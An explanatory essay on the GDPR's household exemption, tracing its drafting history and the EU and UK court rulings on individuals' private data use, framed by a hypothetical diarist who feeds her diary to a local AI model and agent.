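# Private individuals running powerful AI and the limits of household exemptions

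## What is the household exemption?

The household exemption frees people from data-protection law when they handle information about others for purely personal or household purposes. It has been part of European Union law since 1995, and the legislators who wrote it had diaries and address books in mind. It is now Article 2(2)(c) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy statute, which took effect in 2018. The United Kingdom kept the rule after leaving the EU, as Article 2(2)(a) of the UK GDPR.

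Suppose a woman keeps a diary in a text file on her laptop. Over ten years she has written about her sister's illness, a colleague's drinking and a long quarrel with the neighbours, and nobody else reads it. Then she downloads an AI model, gives it the file and asks for a profile of everyone she has mentioned, with dates. Later she connects the model to her email account and tells it to repair her relationships with the people in the diary, and it starts writing to them. Her purpose is private throughout, but for the sister, the colleague and the neighbours, the model emailing them is very different from her keeping a diary.

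### Basic terms

Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. It need not be secret or include a name. The European Commission's *Amended proposal for a Council Directive* (1992), an early draft of the EU's rules, gives examples including telephone numbers, car registration numbers, voices and fingerprints, as well as combinations of details, such as age, occupation and place of residence, that narrow a group down to one person. A description of an unnamed "colleague who drinks" is therefore personal data if a reader could work out who he is. The breadth of the definition is disputed. *GDPR Reform Draft Analysis v2* (2025), by the Vienna-based privacy campaign group noyb, criticises a draft reform under which whether information counts as personal data would depend on the means each holder is likely to use to identify someone.

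Processing is anything done with personal data by automated means, from collecting and storing it to comparing, sharing and erasing it. The *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) applies to processing that is "wholly or partly" automated, so typing a diary into a laptop counts as processing. A paper notebook normally falls outside the law, which covers manual records only when they belong to a structured filing system.

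The controller is the person or body that decides why and how to process personal data, and it has most of the legal duties. A processor, such as a company that rents out storage space, handles the data for the controller and follows the controller's instructions. The definition of a controller isn't limited to companies, although in 1992 the European Commission expected the controller would usually be a company's chief executive. The diarist decides why and how to use her file, so without the exemption she would be its controller.

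An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run, because its trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are publicly available. A local model runs on hardware the user controls, so no company sees the user's prompts or the model's replies. An agent is a model that uses tools such as email, a browser or a code terminal to take actions over many steps with little supervision. The diarist started with a file, then used a local model and later an agent.

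### The text, and what changed after 1995

The GDPR does not apply to processing "by a natural person in the course of a purely personal or household activity". A natural person is a human being, so a company or a club cannot claim the exemption. The exemption's wording is the same as in the European Union's *Directive 95/46/EC* (1995), which the GDPR replaced. Only the recital changed, a paragraph of the preamble that explains an article but is not binding in the same way. The newer recital is quoted below from the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 18 UK GDPR*, and its wording is the same in the EU and UK versions.

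| | 1995 Directive, Recital 12 | GDPR, Recital 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Correspondence and records of addresses | Correspondence and addresses, plus "social networking and online activity" in the context of personal or household activities |
| Work and trade | No mention | The activity has "no connection to a professional or commercial activity" |
| Suppliers of the means | No mention | Controllers and processors that supply the means stay within the law |

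*Home is where the heart is*, by the legal scholar van de Sloot, traces each addition through the drafting papers. The Commission's proposal for the GDPR would have limited the exemption to activities without any "gainful interest". The Article 29 Working Party, which then brought together the EU's national data-protection authorities, objected that people sell unwanted birthday presents online and that children raise sponsorship money for charity runs. Parliament objected too, and the test was dropped. The phrase about professional or commercial activity stayed in the recital. Van de Sloot considers it redundant, since a purely personal activity cannot also be partly commercial, and he could not find out what example the drafters had in mind.

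Members of Parliament also tried and failed to extend the exemption to publication to a limited number of people, although the EU's top court had already made audience size one of its tests. The resulting text mentions social networking as a possible private activity but does not specify how many people may see a post before it stops being private.

### Where the exemption came from

Data-protection law began without a general household exemption. In 1981 the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the field's first binding treaty, Convention 108, for signature. Its drafters were concerned with computing by institutions. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (1981) uses payroll, social security and medical records as its examples of files. Few households then had a computer that could hold comparable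 records.

The Convention did allow a state to exclude certain categories of files by declaration, provided its own data-protection law did not already cover them. Ireland did this for private files when it ratified in April 1990. Its declaration (in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, under *Convention for the Protection of Individuals with regard to Automatic Processing*) relied on an exemption in the Irish Data Protection Act 1988 for data that an individual keeps to manage "personal, family or household affairs" or only for recreation. The Irish Act therefore had a household exemption before the EU Directive, although Van de Sloot writes that no national law did.

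Other states followed with conditions of their own. Belgium's 1993 declaration covered data intended for private, family or household use only while the data kept that purpose. Italy's 1997 declaration excluded data that the individual meant for systematic communication or broadcast. Both conditions address when a private file stops being private, which the EU article does not specify. Ireland's regulator, the Data Protection Commission, still uses the Irish wording in its guidance page *What is the household exemption?*, which includes data kept for recreational purposes, a phrase that the GDPR does not contain. The regulator adds that the exemption ends when the individual uses the data in connection with work or trade, or makes them public.

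At EU level, the exemption dates from the European Commission's first proposal in 1990, which excluded files that an individual held solely for private and personal purposes. The same paragraph would also have excluded the membership files of non-profit bodies such as sports clubs, trade unions and religious organisations. The Commission withdrew that second exclusion in 1992 after criticism, reasoning that individuals would no longer have guaranteed rights if too many types of organisation escaped all obligations. It kept the exception for what it called a "purely private activity", giving the example of an electronic diary.

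The wording kept changing, mostly without explanation. Parliament replaced "purposes" with "activities", and at a late stage "private and personal" became "personal or household". Van de Sloot guesses that Parliament made the first change because an outsider can observe an activity but not a purpose. If he is right, the change matters a good deal for the woman with the laptop. A test of purpose would favour her at every step, because she only wanted to understand her own life and mend some friendships, but a test of activity depends on what she and her software do.

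The Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and other interest groups in EU lawmaking, gave its opinion in April 1991, unanimously according to CORDIS, the EU's research information service. Van de Sloot reports that the Committee supported the exemption but wanted the general principles of Convention 108 to keep applying to private files, "to guard against improper use". The Directive was meant to build on the Convention, so it was odd for it to protect people less than the Convention did. The legislators did not adopt the suggestion.

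The Council of Europe later removed the mismatch by adding a household exemption to its own treaty. Article 3(2) of the modernised treaty, *Convention 108+* (2018), excludes processing by an individual "in the course of purely personal or household activities". For a state bound by the new text, the treaty minimum that the Committee had hoped to preserve no longer covers private files.

### Two reasons for leaving the home alone

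The Commission gave two reasons for the exemption in 1990. It thought that using data only for private purposes was unlikely to invade anyone's privacy. It also regarded household activities as part of private life, which Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects. Inspecting people's diaries to enforce a privacy law would itself invade their privacy.

The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Protocol amending the Convention* (2018) gives a related reason for the exclusion, which is to spare individuals "unreasonable obligations" in their private sphere. Its examples are modest, such as family pictures on a computer or a list of friends' contact details. It allows sharing within a family, a restricted circle of friends or another small group whose members have a relationship of trust. It also describes exempt activities as ones that do not "significantly impinge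 upon the personal sphere of others". That phrase makes harm a limit on the exemption, whereas the Commission had treated the absence of harm as a reason for having one.

The household exemption had two original reasons, which the legislators never ranked: private files are harmless, and private life should be shielded. Both reasons support exempting a diary kept in a drawer or in a file nobody opens, but they can conflict. Van de Sloot gives two examples. One person posts a photograph of somebody else's child in an embarrassing situation on a social network. Another writes on a blog that people should vote for a certain politician. The photograph is more harmful, but it is also closer to family life. The blog post is political and hurts nobody. Someone who relies on the first reason would exempt the blogger first, while someone who relies on the second would start with the photograph.

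The standard examples of exempt activity differ in how sensitive the information is and who sees it. An address file holds little that is sensitive. A diary may hold a great deal, but it normally stays with its author. Correspondence goes to other people and may tell them about a third person who doesn't know the letter exists. The 1995 recital and the GDPR's recital both list correspondence and addresses but omit diaries, even though the Commission had used the diary as its own example. Nobody doubts that a private diary qualifies. Still, the exemption has never been limited to information that stays in one place, and an agent that sends emails is, at least superficially, engaged in correspondence, which the recital has listed since 1995.

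### All or nothing

Where the exemption applies, no GDPR duty applies to the individual. Where it does not, the individual is a controller and has a controller's duties. The preamble to the European Union Directive of 1995 already contained most of them, and the GDPR carries them forward:

- have a legal ground for the processing, such as the consent of the people concerned or a legitimate interest that their rights do not override;
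- collect only what a stated purpose requires, and keep it accurate and secure;
- tell people that their data are in use, show them the data on request, correct mistakes and deal with objections;
- meet stricter conditions for sensitive data, including anything about health.

The GDPR also imposes, among other things, a duty to report serious data breaches to the regulator. These duties would be close to absurd for the diary. The author would need a special justification for writing about her sister's illness, and she would have to tell her colleague about the entries on his drinking and let him read them if he asked. The same duties seem much less absurd for the profiles, or for an agent that quotes those entries in an email to the neighbours. But the law does not allow her to be subject to only some of them, such as the security duty or the duty to answer objections.

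A household exemption can leave the regulator's powers of investigation in place. Some countries did this under the 1995 Directive while exempting personal processing from the data-protection principles, according to van de Sloot's account of a survey by the Article 29 Working Party. The exemption removes only data-protection law. The Working Party repeatedly pointed out that civil-law rules on privacy and on the use of a person's image still apply inside the home, as does the criminal law.

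Under the last sentence of Recital 18, a social network or cloud service is not exempt just because its customer is. This rule works well enough for a firm that uses the customer's data for its own ends, since that firm is itself a controller. It works less well for a firm that only stores a diary on the author's instructions. Such a firm is a processor, but, as van de Sloot observes, it has no controller to answer to. A processor must report a data breach to the controller, and the only possible controller here is the diary's author, to whom the law does not apply.

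Even this partial protection seems to disappear when the model runs locally. Under the recital, the law still applies to controllers and processors, but a developer who publishes a model's parameters and never receives the diary is hard to classify as either for that diary. The sister and the colleague would then have no one, at home or in a company, against whom they could exercise their data-protection rights.

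The people who drafted the exemption accepted gaps of this sort because they expected little to go wrong in them. By 2013 the Working Party doubted this, because private individuals held far more data than in 1995, some of it more sensitive, and could share it with an unlimited audience in a click. But in comments on the modernised Convention that the Council of the European Union (2014) circulated, the Czech delegation argued that the treaty should widen the exemption by dropping the word "purely", because data processing had become so common in private life.

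Both positions date from before an individual could run a capable language model on a laptop. The private-life reason for the exemption is still nearly as strong, because searching someone's diary is no less intrusive when software has already read it. The low-harm reason depends on what a person can do with a file at home, which has changed. This leaves open what should happen to the exemption if only the private-life reason still holds.

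## Which tests has the EU's top court set for private use?

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has ruled on the household exemption in five main cases, and each time it found that the exemption did not apply. The cases involved a parish volunteer's web page, a tax-data service, a home security camera, notes from door-to-door preaching and a YouTube video. All five arose under the 1995 Directive, but lawyers still rely on them because the GDPR's article has the same wording. In each case a national court had asked the CJEU what the Directive meant. The CJEU answered that question and left the national court to decide the outcome, including whether anyone should pay a fine or delete data.

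### Who can see the data

The earliest case is the CJEU's *Lindqvist* (2003). Bodil Lindqvist, a maintenance worker who also volunteered as a catechist in a Swedish parish, had to set up a home page for a computer course. In late 1998 she made pages on her home computer for parishioners preparing for confirmation, and the administrator of the Swedish Church's website linked to them at her request. The pages described her and 18 colleagues, with mildly humorous remarks about their jobs and hobbies, and in many cases gave family circumstances and telephone numbers. She also wrote that one colleague had injured her foot and was working half-time on medical grounds. She had not told her colleagues about the pages, but she removed them as soon as she learned that some were unhappy. A prosecutor still charged her, and a district court fined her 4,000 kronor for failing to notify the regulator,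 handling health data without authorisation and transferring data abroad.

Lindqvist argued that a non-profit leisure page fell outside European Community law because it was not an economic activity. The Swedish government partly agreed. Van de Sloot reports that the Advocate General, who gives the judges a non-binding opinion before they rule, also partly agreed. The Commission objected that exempting every non-commercial page might also exempt pages written to disparage others. The CJEU rejected Lindqvist's argument. It then held, in a single sentence, that the household exemption covers only activities in the course of private or family life, which is "clearly not the case" when someone publishes data on the internet and so makes them accessible to "an indefinite number of people".

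The judges held that the household exemption did not apply because anyone could have opened Lindqvist's pages. They did not ask how many people had read the pages or say how many would be too many. On the separate charge of transferring data abroad, which they decided in her favour, they noted that visitors had to seek the pages out because nothing sent the information to them automatically, but this did not affect the ruling on the exemption.

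The CJEU's *Veropörssi* (2008), better known as Satamedia, concerned two Finnish companies with the same owners. One collected public tax records and printed the names and approximate incomes of about 1.2 million people in a newspaper. The other sold the same information by text message. Companies cannot use the household exemption, but the judges did not mention this. They again relied on the audience, because the companies' purpose was to make the data accessible to "an unrestricted number of people". Van de Sloot suspects that the change from "indefinite" to "unrestricted" comes from translation.

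In Satamedia, the companies were reusing information that was already public. The CJEU held that it remained protected, since otherwise a state could remove the protection from any data by publishing them. An individual therefore cannot escape the law by showing that the information was already available. The court also interpreted the separate exemption for journalism broadly. Anyone can use it, including people outside the media, if their sole object is to disclose information, opinions or ideas to the public. The companies nevertheless lost in *Satakunnan Markkinapörssi Oy and Satamedia Oy v. Finland* (2017), where the European Court of Human Rights concluded that an order restraining the mass publication of the tax data did not violate their freedom of expression.

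### Where the data come from

The CJEU's *Ryneš* (2014) did not involve publication. Unknown people had been attacking Ryneš and his family for several years and had broken the windows of their home more than once. On 5 October 2007, he fixed a camera under the eaves. It filmed his own entrance, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite, without sound, and recorded over old footage when the disk was full. The footage could not be watched live, and only Ryneš had access to the recordings. On the night of 6 October, somebody broke a window with a catapult. The footage made it possible to identify two suspects, and Ryneš gave it to the police.

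One of the suspects then asked the Czech data-protection office whether the camera was lawful. The office found that Ryneš had filmed people in the street without their consent, had not told them and had not reported the system to the office, and it fined him.

The CJEU held that the exemption did not cover the camera because surveillance that covers a public space, "even partially", is "directed outwards from the private setting" of the person who carries it out. Nobody disputed that Ryneš wanted only to protect his family, but his motive did not count at this stage, and neither did his keeping the footage to himself until he needed it.

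In Ryneš, the judges read the exemption narrowly because the Directive aims at a high level of protection for privacy, and because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows exceptions to data protection only as far as is strictly necessary. They also concluded from the word "purely" that the exemption does not cover every personal activity. The Charter argument is less conclusive than it looks, because Article 7 also protects the private life of the person holding the data, and the Commission had given that person's private life as a reason for the exemption in 1990. The judges considered how the exemption would harm the privacy of people on the footpath, but did not discuss what it does for the private life of the person behind the camera.

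They did allow for Ryneš's interests at a later stage. Losing the exemption does not make an activity illegal; it means that the person has to comply with data-protection law, which has some flexibility of its own. The CJEU's press release, *The Data Protection Directive applies to a video recording* (2014), lists three ways in which the Directive could accommodate a homeowner:

- the homeowner can film without consent where this is necessary for a legitimate interest, such as protecting property, health or life;
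- the homeowner need not inform the people filmed if that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort;
- a member state can restrict some duties in order to prevent and prosecute crime or protect the rights of others.

The CJEU did not say whether any of these would have saved Ryneš from his fine. According to a commentary on the law blog Inforrm, the protection of property will probably weigh heavily, though the balance might differ between someone passing in the street and someone visiting the house opposite. The commentary also notes that the Article 29 Working Party had found little consistency in how member states interpreted legitimate interests. It describes weighing interests inside the law as more subtle than an all-or-nothing exemption. However, the homeowner has to do the weighing first, and finds out whether he got it right only when somebody complains.

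### What kind of activity it is

The CJEU's *Tietosuojavaltuutettu v Jehovan todistajat* (2018) concerned notes that Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland took while preaching door to door. The preachers recorded people's names, addresses, religious beliefs and family circumstances as a memory aid for the next visit, without the householders' knowledge. The religious community allocated areas to its preachers and had published guidance on taking notes, but said that it did not require the notes and did not know what was in them. Its congregations also kept a list of people who had asked for no more visits.

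Ryneš had lost because his camera filmed beyond his home. According to van de Sloot, the community tried to use this emphasis on place to argue that its preachers collected data in a domestic setting, the home of the person they were visiting. The CJEU replied that the words "personal or household" describe the activity of the person who processes the data, not that of the person whose data are processed. It then combined its earlier rulings, holding that an activity is not purely personal if its purpose is to make data accessible to an unrestricted number of people, or if it extends even partially to a public space and is therefore directed outwards. Because the judges wrote "or", either ground is enough to rule out the exemption.

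The preachers did not qualify for the exemption because their activity was meant to spread the faith among people who did not share it. In Ryneš, "outwards" had described what the camera could see, but the court now used it for the people the preachers were trying to reach, even though the conversations took place on private doorsteps. This amounts to a separate test of the kind of activity the data serve, although the CJEU did not present it as one. The judges accepted that freedom of religion covers preaching, but held that this does not make preaching a household matter, so an activity can fall outside the exemption even when it is deeply personal to the people who do it.

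The judges added that the preachers made some of the data accessible to "a potentially unlimited number of persons" by passing it to their congregations for the list of people who wanted no visits. Van de Sloot finds this far-fetched if it means that anybody might become a Jehovah's Witness and see the list. The criticism seems right, and the judges hardly needed this argument once they had decided that preaching was directed outwards.

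The judgment covers paper notes as well as computer records, provided the notes are arranged so that a particular person is easy to find. It also makes the community jointly responsible with its members, even if it has no access to their notes. Peers (2018), in *Is Data Protection Coming Home?*, sees no reason to treat political canvassers differently, since they also knock on doors and record what strangers tell them. He notes that the CJEU did not explain how canvassers or preachers could comply, because it had not been asked to. They may need consent on the doorstep, or a legitimate interest in winning votes or converts may be enough.

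### A single upload

The last of the five cases again concerned the audience for the data. Sergejs Buivids filmed officers in a Latvian police station while he was making a statement in proceedings against him, and put the video on YouTube. He said he wanted to draw attention to what he considered unlawful police conduct. The Latvian regulator found that he had not told the officers why he was filming them, and asked him to remove the video. Latvia's Supreme Court asked whether data-protection law should apply to someone who had made only one recording, of public officials at work. In *Buivids* (2019), the CJEU held that one recording is enough, since the Directive applies to "any operation" on personal data.

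The household exemption did not apply to Buivids because he had published the video without restricting access, which opened it to an indefinite number of people. The lawyer Neil Brown quotes this passage of the judgment in SCL's *Buivids* (2019), a commentary for a society of technology lawyers. Van de Sloot thinks the decision also rested on where Buivids was filming, but the passage Brown quotes mentions only the audience. The difference would matter to somebody who films in a police station and keeps the video on a phone. That person would pass the audience test but might still lose the exemption because of where they filmed.

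The CJEU also said that Buivids might qualify for the journalism exemption if his sole object was to inform the public, and left the Latvian court to decide whether it was. Publishing to everyone had ruled out the household exemption, but it supported his claim to the journalism exemption, which was his best remaining argument.

### The tests as a procedure

The CJEU has never set out its tests as a list. Put together, the five judgments give roughly this procedure for someone who holds information about other people:

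1. **Check whether data-protection law could apply at all.** It covers anything done with personal data on a computer, phone or digital camera, even once. It covers paper notes only if their structure makes it easy to find a particular person.
2. **Look at the holder.** The holder must be a human being, and the activity that counts is the holder's own. Visiting somebody else's home does not make the visit a household activity.
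3. **Ask who can see the data.** If the holder makes them accessible to an indefinite number of people, the exemption fails, however few of them look.
4. **Ask where the data come from.** If the holder's recording extends even partly to a public space, the exemption fails, however few people see the result.
5. **Ask what activity the data serve.** It must belong entirely to the holder's private or family life. Trying to win over strangers does not, even when the motive is religious.
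6. **Draw the conclusion.** An activity that passes every step is exempt. If it fails at step 3, 4 or 5, the holder becomes a controller and must look for a justification within the law, such as a legitimate interest or journalism.

In Ryneš, the CJEU singled out letters and address books as purely personal, even if they "incidentally concern" the private life of other people. The judges did not explain how this fits with the rest of the procedure, and most of the problems stem from this omission.

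### The neighbour who limps

Van de Sloot compares two cases. In the first, a woman accidentally films her neighbour walking past the house on the way to work. In the second, she emails a friend a detailed account of seeing the neighbour limp after a very intense medical operation. Read literally, Ryneš puts the film outside the exemption because it captures a public space, while the email seems to fall inside it as correspondence. Yet only the email contains health information, which the law treats as especially sensitive.

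One possible answer is that the email does not concern the neighbour "incidentally", since she is its main subject. But many private letters are mostly about other people. Van de Sloot argues that almost nothing would be left of the exemption if people lost it by seeing someone in public and then writing about them electronically. The same reasoning would exclude a diary, so the woman in the opening example would lose the exemption if she typed up a quarrel with her neighbours that had taken place in the street.

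A better defence of Ryneš is that the camera ran day and night, recorded everyone who passed and made it possible to identify them later, while the email describes one observation of one person. That distinction is sensible, but it depends on how continuous and indiscriminate the recording is, and the CJEU's test was whether the recording covered a public space. In 2014 the court at least limited its ruling to "video surveillance such as that at issue". By 2018, in the preaching case, it was applying the same public-space wording to any activity.

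Brown objects to the tests more generally, arguing that the CJEU confused the subject of the processing with its purpose in Ryneš and made a similar mistake about the audience in Buivids. People openly share holiday videos every day for purely personal reasons, and he doubts that anyone meant to give a child with a new helmet camera the legal duties of a company. The Advocate General in Ryneš, whom van de Sloot quotes, had already reasoned that a person's subjective purpose cannot be objectively verified and makes no difference to the people whose rights are at stake. Lindqvist's good intentions, for example, did not make her colleague with the injured foot any less exposed. Yet the CJEU did consider purpose in the preaching case, where it asked whether an activity's purpose was to make data accessible to an unrestricted number of people.

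Brown's argument about enforcement is stronger. Regulators cannot pursue everyone who posts a cycling video, so he expects them to pursue a few people and leave everyone else with a small risk of enforcement. Something similar had already happened after the Lindqvist ruling. According to van de Sloot, the Commission's impact assessment for the GDPR found that member states limited or ignored the duties of people who used social networks and concentrated on the networks themselves.

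Each test seems to respond to a different harm. Publication can spread information too widely to withdraw it, cameras record people who have no say, and organised visits build up files on strangers. All three are reasonable concerns. If the CJEU made a mistake, it was to treat each test as decisive on its own, so that an activity that causes little of any of these harms can still lose the exemption.

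### How regulators softened the rulings

In 2013, while legislators were negotiating the GDPR, the Article 29 Working Party proposed to replace decisive tests with a list of considerations. As van de Sloot reports it, regulators would have weighed five factors, none of them conclusive:

- whether the data reach an indefinite number of people, or only a limited group of friends, family and acquaintances;
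- whether they concern people with whom the individual has no personal or household relationship;
- whether the scale and frequency of the processing suggest professional or full-time activity;
- whether several people are acting together in a collective and organised way;
- whether the processing could harm people, including by intruding on their privacy.

The factors would not have changed the result for the preachers, who were part of an organised effort and kept notes on the beliefs of strangers. Lindqvist might have won because, although anyone could read her pages, she knew the people on them, acted alone and had no professional aim. Ryneš would have been a close case because the camera filmed strangers continuously, but the footage had only one viewer. The list fits ordinary ideas of private life better than the CJEU's tests do, but it is harder to apply in advance. Van de Sloot warns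 that national courts and regulators could each develop their own interpretation.

The legislators did not write the factors into the GDPR. According to van de Sloot, the European Data Protection Board, which replaced the Working Party, nevertheless reaffirmed them in its guidelines on video devices. The Board gives three examples of recording that it considers exempt. A tourist films a holiday and shows the footage to friends and family. A mountain biker records her descent in a remote area to watch at home. Somebody monitors a fenced garden that only the family regularly enters, using a camera that doesn't film the street or the neighbours' land. The table lists these examples alongside Ryneš's camera and the email about the neighbour.

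| Situation | Who can see the data | Where the data come from | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryneš's camera | Only Ryneš, until he went to the police | His entrance, the footpath and the house opposite | The CJEU refused the exemption |
| Email about the neighbour | One friend | The street | Probably exempt as correspondence |
| Tourist's video | Friends and family | Holiday locations | The Board accepts the exemption |
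| Mountain biker's video | The rider | A remote area | The Board accepts the exemption |
| Fenced garden | The owner | The owner's land | The Board accepts the exemption |

The exemption easily covers the garden and perhaps the mountain bike ride, because hardly any strangers appear. But almost any holiday video includes public places and strangers, so on a literal reading of the rulings the tourist falls outside the exemption, as Ryneš did. The Board reached the opposite result, apparently because the tourist does not make the footage accessible to an indefinite number of people. Van de Sloot sees this as an attempt to soften Ryneš, so that data from a public place can stay within the exemption if the person does not publish them.

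Authorities have also stretched the exemption elsewhere. The Working Party did not rule it out for individuals who gather data from open databases for personal activities. Dutch official guidelines, quoted by van de Sloot, exempted a person who walks down the street with a camera on his jacket and does not pass on the images. Latvia put a similar rule into statute. It exempts private dashboard cameras, though drivers may not disclose the footage without a legal ground. It also exempts home cameras, unless they monitor public space on a large scale or the owner uses "technical aids" to structure the information. Austria and Croatia instead kept such cameras within data-protection law and set conditions for their use.

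None of this binds the CJEU. A tourist who relies on the Board's example is probably safe from regulators in practice, but someone the tourist filmed could still bring a case and cite Ryneš.

### Did Recital 18 change the Lindqvist rule?

In Lindqvist, the CJEU based its reading of the household exemption on two examples in a recital of the 1995 Data Protection Directive, correspondence and records of addresses. The GDPR's Recital 18 added social networking and online activity, so that reading may have to change.

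Van de Sloot thinks that the GDPR arguably overrules the CJEU on this point. A leaked early version of the Regulation included the "indefinite number" test, but the first official draft left it out, and attempts in Parliament to restore it failed. The Working Party had objected strongly to the test, arguing that making a blog or profile available to the whole world should not in itself take someone outside the exemption. It gave the example of a person who blogs about working in a flower shop and mentions customers and other staff, which is very close to what Lindqvist did.

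There are also good arguments that the recital leaves Lindqvist unchanged. A recital cannot amend an article, and the article did not change. The recital also covers social networking only "within the context of such activities", meaning personal or household ones. A family that shares photographs in a closed group fits that description, and exempting it requires no change to Lindqvist.

The failed amendments are weaker evidence than they appear. One of them would have exempted publication to a limited number of people, and legislators who rejected that are very unlikely to have meant to exempt publication to an unlimited audience without saying so. The Board evidently thinks that audience size still matters under the GDPR, because the tourist in its example is exempt only because the footage does not reach an indefinite number of people.

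The CJEU repeated the audience test in the preaching and police-station cases, both of which it decided after the GDPR had taken effect. Both rulings applied the old Directive, so they do not settle whether the test carries over to the GDPR. The case that it does seems stronger, at least for posts that anyone can open.

The law is much less clear about audiences larger than a family group but smaller than the open internet. Van de Sloot asks whether an email to 1,000 friends would still be exempt. On the wording of Lindqvist it should be, because the recipients are a definite number of people. But when the Working Party discussed social networks, it referred to a "high number of contacts", which suggests that even a closed list can become too long. Neither the CJEU nor the legislators have said where the limit is.

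## How have national courts and regulators judged individuals?

National courts have been inconsistent in deciding the cases between a family group and the open internet that the CJEU left unclear. The person relying on the exemption has usually fallen out with somebody, such as a neighbour, a customer, a daughter or a fellow member of a yacht club. The other side then turns to data-protection law, often alongside a claim for harassment or invasion of privacy.

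### Neighbours in a block of flats

The most generous ruling is *Ittihadieh* (2017), from the Court of Appeal of England and Wales. Mr Ittihadieh was on bad terms with the company that managed his building, whose directors were also his neighbours. He sent it a subject access request, which requires a controller to disclose the data it holds about the person asking, and said he intended to sue the company and its directors for discrimination, harassment and personal injury. The company disclosed about 400 documents. He wanted more, but the directors said they held some of the information privately, as his neighbours.

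The Court of Appeal sided with the directors. According to *Yet another subject access judgment* (2017), a post on Panopticon, the blog of the barristers' chambers that acted for the defendant, the judges rejected the argument that the exemption covers only matters within a person's own household. They thought the exemption would also protect someone who emails a friend to ask for a good plumber. A narrow reading risked making criminals of millions of people who had never registered as controllers. Failing to register is no longer a crime in the UK, so this argument against a narrow reading is now much weaker.

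Lord Justice Lewison's other argument, which has held up better, was that making someone hand over data about their household affairs "is itself an intrusion into that person's privacy". He concluded that a court interpreting the exemption has to balance two people's privacy, which the CJEU had not done in Ryneš. He declined to say where the exemption's limit lies, but held that a director's management of the block he lives in directly concerns his private life and household.

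A second appeal, heard together with Ittihadieh's, gives an idea of the burden the directors avoided. After a court ordered further searches for data about a Dr Deer, Oxford University reviewed 500,000 documents at a cost of £116,000 and found 33 more to disclose. A neighbour's inbox would be much smaller, but he would have to search it himself or pay a lawyer to.

### The doorbell and the driveway

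Jon Woodard, an audio-visual technician in the Oxfordshire town of Thame, had four cameras. One was in his doorbell, one was on a windowsill and one was on his shed, facing a shared car park. The fourth was on the end wall of another house and pointed down a driveway, filming none of his own property. He put it up after a frightening encounter with thieves.

Mary Fairhurst lived nearby, used the driveway and owned half of it. Woodard falsely told her that the driveway camera was a dummy. He also sent her images of herself beside his car and said he had reported them to the police as showing a suspicious stranger. The judge found that he had recognised her and had reported nothing. Fairhurst left home in April 2019 and had not moved back by the time of the judgment.

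In *Fairhurst v Woodard*, decided by the County Court in October 2021, nobody disputed that Woodard was a controller, so Judge Melissa Clarke went straight to whether he had complied with the law. Her judgment therefore does not settle whether the exemption covers home cameras, and is more useful as an example of what happens to a householder outside the exemption.

The judge considered each camera separately, and pictures separately from sound. She found the doorbell's pictures lawful because they would catch Fairhurst only incidentally as she walked along a public street, and Woodard had a legitimate interest in protecting his home. The driveway camera was unlawful because Woodard could have protected his cars with a camera that focused on his own parking spaces. He said he could not afford one, but the judge noted that he had produced no evidence of the price and that one of the cars was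 a high-performance Audi.

The sound recordings were a bigger problem. Simon Steen, a solicitor who gave evidence for Fairhurst, had tested similar devices at his own house by walking away from them and counting aloud until the app no longer played back his voice. The limit was about 53 feet for a camera like the one on the shed and 68 feet for the doorbell. The judge acknowledged that Steen was not a sound expert and that conditions in Thame might differ, but she had no better evidence. The devices could pick up people who were unaware of them. She held that recording sound over such distances was unlawful for the shed, driveway and doorbell cameras, since Woodard could have prevented crime with much less.

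So the same doorbell produced lawful video and unlawful audio. The CJEU had this kind of weighing in mind when it said in Ryneš that data-protection law could accommodate a homeowner, and it gives a more sensible answer than asking only whether a camera can see the street. But it is hard on people who use a doorbell as sold. When the dispute began, owners could not switch off the microphone. The manufacturer added that option in 2020.

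Fairhurst also won her harassment claim. Her nuisance claim failed, partly because of a Court of Appeal ruling on overlooked homes that the Supreme Court overturned in 2023. Preston (2021), in *Fairhurst v Woodard, Neighbour CCTV harassment and data protection claim succeeds*, corrected press reports that Woodard faced a £100,000 fine. The court had not yet decided the damages, and the figure may have included legal costs.

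The case also shows that a right against a neighbour may be of little use if the neighbour doesn't cooperate. Fairhurst's friend Ruggero Franich learned from the police that they had received footage of him visiting her house on several dates. By his account, he made a subject access request to Woodard, who denied having any of his data.

### The gardener and his company

Alasdair Cameron, a landscape gardener, ran his business through a company. His client Mark Harrison, who headed a property investment firm, ended their contract on 7 May 2022 in a dispute partly over unpaid bills. In calls that afternoon, Harrison warned that Cameron would get a visit from "two of my friends from Manchester" if he removed any materials. Cameron recorded two of the calls by playing them through his car's speakers and filming the dashboard with a spare phone his children used for games.

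Besides his wife, Cameron sent the recordings to two relatives, five friends and five people who worked for his company. The relatives and friends then passed the recordings or a transcript to three more people. Within weeks, copies were also circulating in the property industry, though the court had no evidence of how they got there. Harrison believed the recordings had cost him more than £10 million by spoiling a bid for a shopping centre in Chester. He wanted the names of the 15 people and made subject access requests to both Cameron and the company. He did not claim damages in this case.

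In *Mark Harrison v Alasdair Cameron & Anor* (2024), Mrs Justice Steyn made two rulings about Cameron himself. The first was that the household exemption did not cover him, even when he sent the recordings to family and friends. He said he had acted as a father and husband, to get advice and to make sure people knew about the threats in case Harrison carried them out. Steyn found that he was honest and that the threats were real. But she held that the activity was not "purely" personal, because the recordings were of business calls, his company held them, and he was also seeking advice about the lost contract.

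Secondly, Cameron was not a controller. He had recorded and shared the calls as a director, so the law treated his decisions as the company's, and Steyn dismissed the claim against him. She added that a person who falls outside the household exemption may still be a controller. A director who acts without the company's authority may become one personally.

The company accepted that it was the controller. Steyn held that people who make a subject access request can choose to be told the recipients' actual names rather than only their categories. But UK law lets a controller withhold information that identifies somebody else if disclosing it without that person's consent would be unreasonable. Harrison had threatened Cameron, and Harrison's solicitors had written individually to about two dozen of the company's employees, sometimes threatening legal proceedings. The company could therefore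 reasonably withhold all 15 names from Harrison. Steyn said she would have reached the same result if Cameron had been the controller.

Losing the exemption therefore had no consequence for Cameron beyond the litigation, but only because he traded through a company. A gardener working under his own name would probably have been the controller of the recordings. He could still have withheld the names, but he would have owed Harrison the GDPR's other duties, including for recordings he had sent to his wife.

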